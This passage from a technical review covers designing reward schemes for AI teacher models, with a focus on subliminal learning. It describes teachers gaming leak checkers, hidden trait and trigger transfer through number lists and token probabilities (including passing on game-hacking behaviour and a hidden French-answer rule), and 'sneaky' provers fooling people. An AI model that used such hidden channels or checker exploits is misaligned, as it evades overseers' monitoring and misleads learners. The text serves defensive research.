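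These choices greatly change the results. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found leaks in 29% of conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Macina and colleagues found them in 93% with the same model. Macina and colleagues also measured an 83% leak rate for the trained tutor from the earlier project, whose penalized versions had all scored 25% or less on the original check. Both teams took their problems from the same collection, but their conversations, judges and definitions differed. A leak rate therefore means little without its definition, and a designer should read a few dozen conversations before trusting the rate.

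The teacher can also learn to exploit the checker, which has the same weaknesses as a student pool. Requiring every verdict to be positive means taking the minimum over judges. If four independent verdicts each wrongly reject 5% of good conversations, the rule rejects about 19% of them. In return, it misses fewer leaks, since two independent verdicts that each miss 30% would together miss only 9%. But two verdicts from one model with the same instructions are far from independent, so together they could still miss close to 30%.

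Using checkers from different model families should help with this, and at least one should be unrelated to the teacher. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a Qwen tutor with a Qwen checker, but measured the leak rates in the table with Google's Gemma, which is from another family. A designer can also run an independent checker throughout training. If the checker used for the reward reports fewer and fewer leaks while the independent one doesn't, the teacher is learning to get past the first checker.

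## Hidden signals between teachers and students of the same origin

A checker that reads the teacher's output can only catch cheating that is visible there. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait, so the checker may find nothing wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Nature* in 2026. Their experiments suggested preventing it by using students that don't descend from the same model as the teacher. Later work has found that this removes most, but not all, of the effect.

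### Owls in lists of numbers

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers tell a language model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might write 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
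4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, trains on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal. They ask the same of a control student, which trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

The student names owls more often than the control does, although it has trained only on numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) extended the experiment to politicians and found that the effect can be very large. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher instructed to love Trump. But the effect is erratic. Numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen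 less likely to name those animals, and a third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, but it ranked the biased list higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Students that read the teacher's output without training on it are probably much less exposed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the trait by placing the data in a model's context and failed. Passing on the trait seems to require a change in the student's weights, so the rest of this section covers students that train on the output.

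### Why shared starting weights help the signal through

According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, if a student starts from the teacher's original weights, training it on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it answers a number question with w₁ + w₂ and an animal question with w₂ alone, where a higher animal answer means a greater liking for owls. Training on owls raises the teacher's w₂ by 1, which also raises its answer to the number question by 1. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights then trains to match the teacher on the number question. Both weights affect that answer equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.5. The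 student's liking for owls therefore rises half as much as the teacher's, even though it trained only on the number question.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change that owl training made to the teacher's weights. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η, taken to reduce half the squared difference, changes the student's weights by

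η J(x)ᵀJ(x) Δ

Multiplying this by Δ measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ [η J(x)ᵀJ(x) Δ] = η ‖J(x)Δ‖²

Because a square can't be negative, any input moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if the input brings out no difference between them. The topic of the training data therefore doesn't have to match the trait.

A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides owls, so its steps need not line up with Δ. In the small example, an unrelated model might store its preference for owls in a third weight that has no effect on the number question. The argument therefore guarantees a push only when the teacher and student share starting weights, though it doesn't rule out a push between unrelated models.

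In early experiments, Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. An unrelated student therefore seemed to be a complete defence against hidden signals.

### What remains when the student is unrelated

Comparing GPT-4.1 with Qwen changes everything about the student at once. Tang and colleagues changed one thing at a time, using Pythia-160M, a small open language model that exists in several versions. Some versions share their starting weights but saw the training data in a different order, and others share the order or neither. (Tang and colleagues had to train some of the versions themselves, for a reason explained below.)

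The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal. The teacher then wrote number lists, and students trained on 10,000 of them. The researchers measured transfer as the probability the student assigned to the animal's name minus the probability a matched control student assigned to it. They tested each pair of models with hundreds of combinations of teacher and student training settings. A run counted as a success only if the student assigned the animal a higher probability than every control student for that pair, regardless of the control's settings.

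| Student compared with teacher's base model | Successful runs | Median gain of successful runs, in points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |

Tang and colleagues counted 5,010 successes in the last row, far more than chance would explain. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, the count would have exceeded 586 only one time in twenty.

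The medians cover only successful runs. The 0.8 points in the last row is the median of the 19% of runs that succeeded, so the typical run probably gained even less. The medians also combine four animals in proportions that vary between rows. The preference for dogs passed most easily, and dogs make up 63% of the successes in the second row but only 19% in the last. For dogs alone, the medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6 points, so the fall from the same model to an unrelated one is about ninefold, compared with 44-fold in the pooled figures.

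The rise from 3.3 to 5.6 doesn't mean that sharing a data order protects the student. Fewer dog runs succeeded when both weights and data order differed (14% against 28%), and averages over all dog runs, successful or not, showed no clear difference between the two conditions. On those averages, which better reflect the overall effect, students from the teacher's own base model gained 45 points more than students that shared neither weights nor data order.

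The largest gain, 61.1 points, came from one run out of 26,879. Only about 1% of the runs in that row gained more than 9.4 points. Such outliers hardly matter when the transfer is accidental, but reinforcement learning selects for them, so a rewarded teacher might end up closer to the largest gain than to the median. However, part of the variation came from the student's training settings, which a teacher doesn't control.

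Separate origins made less difference in OLMo, a family of larger models. The teachers there preferred elephants, and the median gain among successful runs fell from 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model to 2.5 when both their starting weights and pretraining text differed. Sharing only the starting weights gave no detectable advantage over sharing neither. The preference for dogs also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, where 18% of runs succeeded with a median gain of 1.9 points. It passed between Pythia and OLMo too, which have different architectures, with 14% of runs succeeding and a median gain of 2.5 points.

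These students trained for a long time. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after 20 passes through the data, by which point the students had also become worse at ordinary language. Transfer to unrelated Pythia students was still rising at the end, whereas transfer within one model had usually peaked earlier. A scheme like SOAR, which trains each student for only 10 to 20 steps, gives an unrelated student much less opportunity to pick up a weak signal. (In OLMo, the training hardly affected the students' language ability, so a designer can't count on visible damage as a warning.)

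The strength of transfer also depends on its direction. One retrained copy of Pythia-160M passed its preference strongly to the original model but picked up little in return. Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in pretraining and found that some checkpoints transmitted well but acquired poorly, while others did the reverse. A designer checking whether a signal passes from teacher to student should therefore test that direction, because the signal may pass even when transfer is weak in the other direction or within the teacher's own model.

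### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The students discussed so far trained on text that the teacher wrote. Developers also train students to match the probabilities that a teacher assigns to every possible next token at each position in a text. These probabilities carry far more information than a single chosen token.

It also removes the protection that separate origins give. In the version Tang and colleagues tested, the student wrote the text, a filter excluded passages that mentioned animals, and the teacher supplied only probabilities. Every Pythia student had a stronger preference than its control, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. Among pairs of different models, including models of different sizes and families, the preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more from the other model's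 teacher than from a teacher built on its own base.

The student may learn much of the teacher's preference directly, without a hidden code. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many places where the text doesn't mention bears, and the student can learn those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal names from the comparison, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Some still passed between copies of Pythia-160M, but other words related to bears may have remained in the comparison.

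A teacher's probabilities can also pass on information that ordinary text doesn't. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, then had it answer unrelated instructions and continue lists of words. The predictions of a related student that learned from the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, while those of a student trained on the same text without the probabilities explained none.

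In another experiment, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Related students that received the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered 23.5% of such questions in French and none of the others. Sampled numbers alone could also pass on the rule, but only with a data set 50 times as large. Such a hidden rule would be useful to a colluding teacher and student, because the student could respond to something that appears only in the test.

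### A skill that did not cross

A teacher wouldn't normally earn any reward for passing on a preference for owls, because the test measures something else. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls*, the trait that passed to the student was a skill scored by a test, which is much closer to a setup that rewards the teacher for the student's improvement.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in short strings of words. This teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, filtered to exclude anything about letters or spelling. A student with the same base model trained on these answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When training changed only the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

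If letter counting had been the rewarded test, the teacher would have earned 17 to 32 points without giving any counting lessons. A second test of letter counting would confirm the student's improvement, because it is real. But the lessons would be of little use to a student that came from another model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained an unrelated model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on data from a Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

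This null result is compatible with the transfer in Pythia. With 3,300 test questions, sampling error is about half a point per score, so a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Most unrelated Pythia students gained less than 2 points. The letter-counting experiment also tried only one pair of models in one direction, while Tang and colleagues needed thousands of runs to see the effect clearly. A skill may also be harder to pass on than a tendency to say "dog". The null result is encouraging for designers, because a student-improvement reward is based on skills, but one pair of models isn't much evidence.

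When a teacher and student share an origin, the student can pick up bad behavior along with skills. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win was to hack the game. Students trained on the teacher's number lists, again with probabilities, hacked in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A reward based on mathematics scores would not detect this change.

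### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about what carries the signal, and the answer affects which students are safe.

An early proposal was that certain words and numbers are entangled, so that raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also makes it write some unrelated numbers more often. But transfer persisted after other researchers removed the entangled tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns to shift its own activations in much the same way. When Blank and colleagues removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

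On this account, unrelated students would be safe because different models represent the same concept in different directions. In one test, steering an OLMo model with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers a biased Qwen model had written. But Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the full effect even within one model. The account also fits skills less well. On the random-network task, the best single vector Dubiński and colleagues could find matched the student on inputs like those in training, but on inputs in between it explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

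Hadley and Gultepe attribute the signal to accidental connections in a model's weights that mean nothing outside that model. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. This made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that teacher and student must share their starting weights, but the results in Pythia and OLMo contradict this, at least for weak transfer.

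Their experiment suggests that noise shared by teacher and student may strengthen the hidden signal. A designer who varies students by adding noise to one checkpoint should therefore add it only to the student and draw new noise each time. It is still unknown whether noise in the student alone weakens the signal.

If all the connections between a model's traits and its output were accidental, unrelated models would pick up nothing. But some may come from the pretraining text. A model that favors cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and another model trained on similar text could make the same connection. Hadley and Gultepe give this example and argue that such connections are not the main cause, but shared text could explain a small effect between unrelated models.

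The frequencies of the numbers also carry part of the signal in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in a reply. In Pythia, students trained on these draws acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. This is less surprising given that the Pythia teachers in this test had learned to stop after about one number, so the first number was nearly the whole reply. In OLMo, students trained on the random draws acquired only 5% to 36%. A check of word or number frequencies might therefore catch some signals, but it would miss those that depend on order or context.

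The training method also affects how strongly a teacher's preference passes to a student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training only a small added module. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that LoRA greatly strengthens the effect but isn't essential. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible module named cats 87% of the time, while a student that had updated all its weights did so 3% of the time. With far more data, students that updated all their weights acquired the preference too. Penalties that hold a student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect. So the inexpensive training that a designer would naturally choose for hundreds of students is also the kind that transmits hidden preferences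 most strongly.

### Leaks that nobody rewarded

None of the teachers in these experiments was rewarded for passing on a trait. The researchers gave each teacher a preference or a skill, collected its output and trained the students on it. The results therefore measure how much teachers transmit by accident, and a teacher rewarded for each successful transmission might transmit more.

Such a teacher would start with an advantage if its student were related to it. Its ordinary output might already raise the student's score slightly through the hidden signal, and each update would make the outputs that raise it more become more likely. The first step is harder with an unrelated student, because the accidental signal is weaker and a noisy reward may hide it. But the 61-point outlier and the QR code that a teacher wrote into GPT-2 both suggest that results from unselected data don't reliably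 predict what selected data can do. An informative experiment would reward one teacher for the scores of a related student and another for those of an unrelated student, using lessons with no legitimate connection to the test, and compare how fast the two rewards rise.

Unrelated weights also don't prevent a teacher and student from developing a code through joint training, so a designer still has to replace the students.

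### Choosing students of separate lineage

A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints and training data that it comes from. The first rule is to keep models that share the teacher's lineage out of the student pool, including other fine-tuned versions of its base model. If a few of them remain in a varied pool, the other students lower the average reward for a hidden lesson but don't eliminate it. SOAR's design is the most exposed to hidden signals because its teacher and student start as the same model.

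The students should also have separate lineages, since a signal that reaches one student may reach its relatives. A small model trained on a larger model's probabilities is related to the larger model even though they share no weights.

Students should learn from the teacher's text and never from its probabilities, because separate origins did not consistently protect students that learned from probabilities. Learning from text is less efficient, and it isn't entirely safe either. Filtered prose can carry traits across model families, apparently through traces of meaning that the filters miss. Where the budget allows, some students should update all their weights instead of a small module, though this is a weaker safeguard because enough data can overcome it.

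The designer also has to check that supposedly separate models started from different weights. Tang and colleagues had planned to use three published variants of Pythia-160M that were labeled as having different starting weights. The variants' weights did differ from the original's at step 0, before training, but were identical to them at step 1, apparently because something had reset them. To confirm that the finished models came from these identical weights, the researchers checked rows of the token table for tokens that never appear in the training data. Such rows only shrink during training, and in the finished models they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1.

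Three models with different seed labels had the same starting weights and data order as the original. Tang and colleagues trained two replacements from scratch. They also found that some variants meant to share a data order with each other did not.

A comparison at step 0 alone would have missed the mistake, so the designer should compare the first checkpoints saved after training begins. The distance between two independent random draws of the same size is about √2 times the length of either, because they are nearly at right angles, while the distance between identical weights is zero. The comparison should cover only weights that start out random, because 98 of the 148 weight tables in Pythia-160M begin with the same values in every version.

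Identical seeds don't guarantee identical models either. When Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original seeds on different hardware, transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same starting weights but different data orders, presumably because tiny numerical differences had accumulated during training. This makes it somewhat less worrying to discover late that two students share a seed, but they are still much more alike than students with different starting weights.

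When a published model comes without early checkpoints, as many do, the designer can test for a connection by planting a harmless preference in a copy of the teacher, having it write number lists, and training the candidate student on them alongside a control. The designer should try several training settings, because most settings showed nothing even where a signal could pass. The test should also cover more than direct questions about the planted preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that in 678 of 900 comparisons within single model families, some other trait of the same kind increased more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Feng and colleagues add that some students give an unrelated one-word answer when asked for their favourite animal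 but keep mentioning the teacher's animal in stories. A student that picks up the preference in any of these ways doesn't belong in the pool, though a student that passes may still respond to a signal that the test didn't include.

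## Testing the teacher on kinds of student it never trained with

Checks on students' lineage can only catch signals that somebody thought to plant. A broader check is to have the finished teacher teach a kind of student that never affected its reward. A trick that depends on a peculiarity of the training students should then earn little reward, even if nobody has identified the trick.

### Running the test

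The transfer gap (the gain of training-type students minus that of held-out types) is hard to interpret alone, because some students learn less than others from any teacher. The designer should therefore measure the same gap for the teacher as it was before training and subtract it:

excess gap = transfer gap of the trained teacher − transfer gap of the untrained teacher

Suppose the training students gain 12 points with the trained teacher and 6 with the untrained one, while the held-out students gain 5 and 3. The gap between the two groups is 7 points with the trained teacher and 3 with the untrained one, so the excess is 4. Training the teacher added 6 points to the training students' gain but only 2 to the held-out students' gain, so a third of the improvement carried over.

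The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide how the held-out students should differ from the training students.
2. Before training starts, write down the held-out types, the test problems and the largest excess gap that would be acceptable.
3. Check that the held-out students can learn from lessons of known quality. A student that learns from nobody will make every teacher look as if it had cheated.
4. Train the teacher, and keep the held-out types out of the reward, the choice of settings and the choice of checkpoint.
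5. Have the trained and untrained teachers teach both groups of students, using the same problems.
6. Compute the excess gap and an uncertainty interval around it.

The first step determines what the test can detect. For instance, students that differ only in their starting weights won't expose a trick that relies on the architecture. If the teacher's output is meant for other companies' models, the held-out types should include a model from a family that isn't in the pool.

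It helps to test the teacher on several held-out students, each a little less like the training students than the last. Suppose a teacher's training adds 12 points for the checkpoint it trained with, 11 for a smaller model of the same family and 3 for a model from another family. The drop between families suggests that the gain depends on something the first family shares, such as its tokenizer or pretraining data. A single held-out student that differed in every way at once would show the drop but not its cause.

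Early tests changed the student's network and its data at the same time. Fan and colleagues trained their data-selecting teacher with a 32-layer network on half of CIFAR-10, and it then sped up training for a 110-layer network on the other half. The teacher also transferred between handwritten digits and colour photographs in both directions, with a different network for each type of image. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, a teacher learned to adjust students' step size on synthetic problems, with no convolutional networks among its students. It then helped such networks on digits and pictures of clothing, but on CIFAR-10 a well-chosen constant step size did better. The data, batch size and network had all changed, so the failure can't be traced to the new architecture. Both teachers also had little room to game their reward, since one only chose which existing examples to keep and the other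 only set the step size.

The designer can compute the interval by resampling the test problems. A script draws as many problems as the test contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the excess gap, using the same drawn problems for every student and both teachers. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of problems, and the variation from training runs or the choice of student types can easily be larger.

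### When an honest teacher shows a gap

An excess gap can come from an honest teacher as well as from an exploit, because a good teacher fits its lessons to its students. If all the training students are weak at fractions, an honest teacher will learn to spend time on fractions, and held-out students who already know them will gain less.

One way to separate the two is to choose held-out students that need nearly the same lessons as the training students. Models that differ only in their pretraining seed, for example, should know about the same things and make similar mistakes. If a teacher helps one such model far more than several others, a lesson pitched at the right level is an unlikely explanation. A gap that appears only between students of different ability is less suspicious, and it should mostly disappear when the held-out students match the training students in ability.

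Another way to test the teacher is to have an unrelated model change the wording, order and layout of its lessons while keeping their meaning, then teach the original students with the rewritten lessons. A lesson that works by explaining fractions should still work after rewriting, but one that relies on a trick involving exact tokens should not. The designer should also have the untrained teacher's lessons rewritten for comparison, because rewriting may itself improve or damage a lesson.

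*DIVER* does something very similar with synthetic training images. It starts with images that the method MTT made using a simple convolutional network, ten for each category of cat in a subset of ImageNet. A pretrained image generator then redraws them without access to the original photographs. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training images | Network used to make them | Other architectures, on average |
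|---|---|---|
| Original synthetic images | 37.1 | 16.1 |
| Compressed and reconstructed | 31.6 | 21.8 |
| Redrawn by the generator | 28.3 | 26.7 |

Redrawing cut the gap from 21 points to less than 2. The score on the original network fell by 9 points, which suggests that at least 9 points had depended on details only that network could use. The rise on the other architectures is harder to interpret because the generator had been trained on ImageNet and added information from that training. On a different subset, the original synthetic images taught unfamiliar architectures no better than randomly chosen photographs did (18.9% against 19.6%). Optimizing for the first network alone was enough to produce images that relied on its details, without any intent to trick it.

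Rewriting a lesson won't remove a trick that lies in its meaning. If one model loses points because it doesn't box its final answer, a reminder to box it will remain in any faithful rewrite. For tricks like this, the designer has to look at which mistakes the lessons corrected.

### SHERPA's students

SHERPA, the tutoring system of Xu and colleagues, provides the fullest test of a language-model teacher on held-out students. The teacher is Qwen3-8B, and every student in the main experiment is Qwen3-1.7B with frozen weights. The teacher and student discuss a maths problem for up to ten turns, and the student then attempts it eight times with the conversation in its context. Training used 759 problems, and testing used another 528.

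The students differ in which of the teacher's messages they receive. Another language model first checks whether each message suits the student's preference. If it doesn't, the student never sees it, and the teacher gets a scripted complaint instead. The teacher trained with four types of student. One prefers feedback on what is right or wrong in its latest attempt, another an explanation of the current subgoal, and a third a comparison of two approaches, while the fourth has no preference. The teacher was then tested on three new types, which preferred reasons for each step, a demonstration of exactly one step, or an independent check of a result.

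Without help, the student solved 36% of the test problems. The untrained teacher raised this to 47.9% on the held-out types of student, and training a teacher only with the no-preference student barely improved on that, at 48.3%. The teacher trained with all four training types reached 65.1%, 17 points above the untrained teacher.

The difference is smaller against the other teachers that trained with a single type of student. Xu and colleagues report those teachers' accuracies in an appendix, and the table shows them as points gained over the untrained teacher.

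| Type used in training | Improvement on the types used in training | Improvement on the held-out types | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 9.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Feedback on attempts | 21.8 | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| Subgoals | 26.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| Comparisons | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| All four | 22.9 | 17.2 | 5.7 |

On the held-out students, the varied teacher scored about 5 points higher than the best teacher trained on a single type, and about 10 points higher than the average of the four single-type teachers. The choice of student type mattered as much as the number of types. The teacher trained on subgoals did slightly better than the varied one on the four training types (74.5% against 72.0%).

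A small excess gap doesn't show that a teacher is good. The teacher trained on comparisons has nearly as small a gap as the one trained on varied students, but it helped the held-out students less than half as much. A teacher that learned nothing would have no excess gap, so the designer should always report the improvement on held-out students alongside the gap.

An untrained teacher can be a misleading baseline, so a strong outside teacher is a useful second one. The untrained teacher had a gap of only 1.2 points, compared with 6.9 for SHERPA's varied teacher. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model that had not trained with any of these students, had a gap of 11.6 points (75.0% against 63.4%). The held-out types may simply be harder for any good teacher to satisfy, which a weak teacher's results wouldn't reveal. If so, some of SHERPA's excess gap over the untrained teacher doesn't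 come from fitting the training students.

### One student type that hardly gained

With the varied teacher, accuracy averaged 65.1% across the three students, but the gain over the untrained teacher was much smaller for one of them. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 77.1% for the student that needed reasons, from 41.5% to 66.4% for the one that needed checks, and only from 47.8% to 51.8% for the one that needed a single step. All four teachers trained with one type of student did worse on this last student than the untrained teacher.

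Training slightly lowered the share of messages the one-step student accepted, from 25.7% with the untrained teacher to 21.3% with the varied teacher. Accuracy still rose because the accepted messages were more useful. The first accepted message added 13.9 points, up from 4.9 with the untrained teacher.

The pattern also held across all seven types, where the share of accepted messages rose from 44.6% to 57.4% and the benefit of the first accepted message rose from 4.1 to 24.7 points. Most of the improvement thus seems to come from better explanations, and less from matching each student's preference. The explanations may teach better in general, or they may suit Qwen3-1.7B in particular. The seven types can't distinguish these possibilities because they all run on that model.

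Differences between student types also affect the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling problems, which gives about 2 points either way on overall accuracy. They also trained the varied teacher with three different seeds, and its accuracy on the held-out types was 65.1%, 61.5% and 66.7%, with transfer gaps of about 7, 9 and 7 points. Even the worst run beat the best teacher trained with one student type, but only by 1.6 points, and each single-type teacher was trained only once.

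Luck in the choice of student types is much harder to rule out. The three held-out types improved by 22.7, 4.0 and 24.9 points. If they were a random sample of possible preferences, a 95% interval for the average improvement would run from about −11 to 46 points. Testing on more problems wouldn't narrow it much, so a designer who wants to generalize to new types needs to test more types, even if each one gets fewer problems.

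### Changing the model underneath

Xu and colleagues also tested their teachers, without further training, on students built from two other models. The results are averages over all seven preferences.

| Teacher | Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| Trained with the no-preference student | 52.0% | 13.1% | 33.1% |
| Trained with four types | 69.0% | 21.7% | 53.5% |

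This is stronger evidence than the test on held-out preferences. The teacher trained with one type did slightly better than the untrained teacher with the Qwen student, but worse with the Gemma and Llama students. Even on the preference it trained with, it gained 9.9 points with Qwen but lost 2.2 with Gemma and 3.7 with Llama. A reimplementation of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method, which also uses one kind of student, gained 4 points with Qwen but almost nothing with the other models.

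The varied teacher kept 16 of its 20 points of improvement when it taught Llama and 7 when it taught Gemma. Gemma learned much less than the other models from every teaching strategy the researchers tried, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher had overfitted to Qwen.

Surprisingly, varying preferences on one model helps with other models. Perhaps a teacher that has to satisfy several kinds of checks can't settle on one style of message that happens to suit Qwen, and has to learn explanations that work more generally. The experiment doesn't test this. It also used the same checks and scripted complaints with all three models, so the students were only partly new.

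### Students that differ only in their instructions

A much simpler way to make new types of student is to tell one model to behave in different ways. To test this, Xu and colleagues removed the check for preferences and wrote each preference into the student's instructions. They then paired six fixed teaching strategies with the six preferences. If the preferences had mattered, each student would have gained most from the strategy that matched its preference, but the matching strategies had no clear advantage.

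These students were supposed to reply with only a complaint when a message didn't suit them, but they did so just 28.9% of the time. More often, they complained and then kept solving the problem. Six such students behave almost like one student, so holding out two of them would show a small transfer gap whatever the teacher had learned. Before relying on a held-out type, the designer should confirm that some lessons help that type but not the training students, or the reverse.

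SHERPA's checks make the student types respond differently, but the teacher can also tell from the scripted complaints which type it is facing. For example, the student that wants subgoals asks for the current subgoal in almost those words. An adaptive tutor needs this information, but real students often can't give it as clearly. SHERPA's held-out types are therefore easier to teach than most new students would be.

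Recognizing its student could also help a teacher cheat, because random draws then offer little protection. The teacher can learn a separate trick for each training type and use it only where it works. Testing on new types should still expose these tricks, because none was made for those types. But a trick that works on Qwen3-1.7B regardless of its preference would raise all seven scores in the main experiment. The tests with Gemma and Llama make it unlikely that such a trick explains most of SHERPA's gains, but they don't rule out tricks with smaller effects.

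A designer can look for selective cheating by swapping the complaints so that one type sounds like another. An honest teacher will choose the wrong approach and have more messages rejected, but the messages that get through should help about as much as before. If they help much less, the teacher may have been using something other than good explanations.

### People as the last held-out student

If a teacher is meant for people, people are the most important held-out students to test it on. So far, researchers have mostly asked people to rate these teachers and have not measured what anyone learned from them.

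Xu and colleagues showed 96 high school teachers pairs of replies to a student, one from SHERPA's teacher model trained with varied students and one from the untrained model. The teachers preferred the SHERPA model's reply in 79.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The preference was about as strong for two kinds of request not used in training. But the student's message stated what kind of help the student wanted, so the model didn't have to infer it. The comparison also left out the teacher models trained with one type of student, so it can't show whether training with varied students caused the preference.

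A teacher's replies can apparently earn much higher ratings without teaching new students more. On MathTutorBench, where a model trained to judge teaching compares tutors' replies with those of human teachers, the untrained teacher scored 52.5% and the varied one 79.2%. The teacher trained only with the no-preference student scored 73.4%, although it had hardly improved the results of held-out students and had made Llama's worse.

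Another approach is to make the simulated students more like people. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the records of real chess players, first on many players together and then on one at a time. The simulators predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 instructed to imitate the same player. After reading a tutor's advice, the simulators changed a bad move to the recommended one 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. However, this test measured whether the simulators switched to the best move, not whether they did what the real player would have done after the same advice, so a simulator that obeyed every hint would score well.

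Yang and colleagues then used the simulator trained on all players as the student when training a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a real player's bad move, the simulator chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures the improvement. Eight competitive players rated the trained tutor against the same tutor without this training and against one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

| Tutor | Replies without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) |
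|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 |

Part of this can be explained without better students. The StudentSim reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a bonus for the preferred teaching style, while the GPT-5.4 reward had neither. The penalty alone may explain the rise in accuracy. An experiment that gave both tutors the same penalty and bonus would show how much the simulator contributed.

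The drop for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 is potentially more worrying, because that tutor became less accurate while training to improve a student's moves. A capable student may find the right move despite a wrong explanation, in which case the tutor isn't penalized for the mistake. But a difference of 4 percentage points is only three replies out of 74, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

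Older research shows that both good and bad habits can carry over from models to people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Each round, they trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, which made it harder to fool. Like a student, the verifier read the larger model's output and its response determined the reward, though it judged solutions rather than learning to solve problems.

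People were the held-out readers. They had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the prover had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to judge. When it had trained against the small verifiers, people became more accurate and faster at judging its helpful solutions as the rounds went on. They also became worse at spotting the errors in its sneaky solutions. (The second result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.)

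So a teacher rewarded for student improvement could succeed with people and still be using exploits that work on both models and people. Misleading solutions that small models accept may also mislead people in a hurry.

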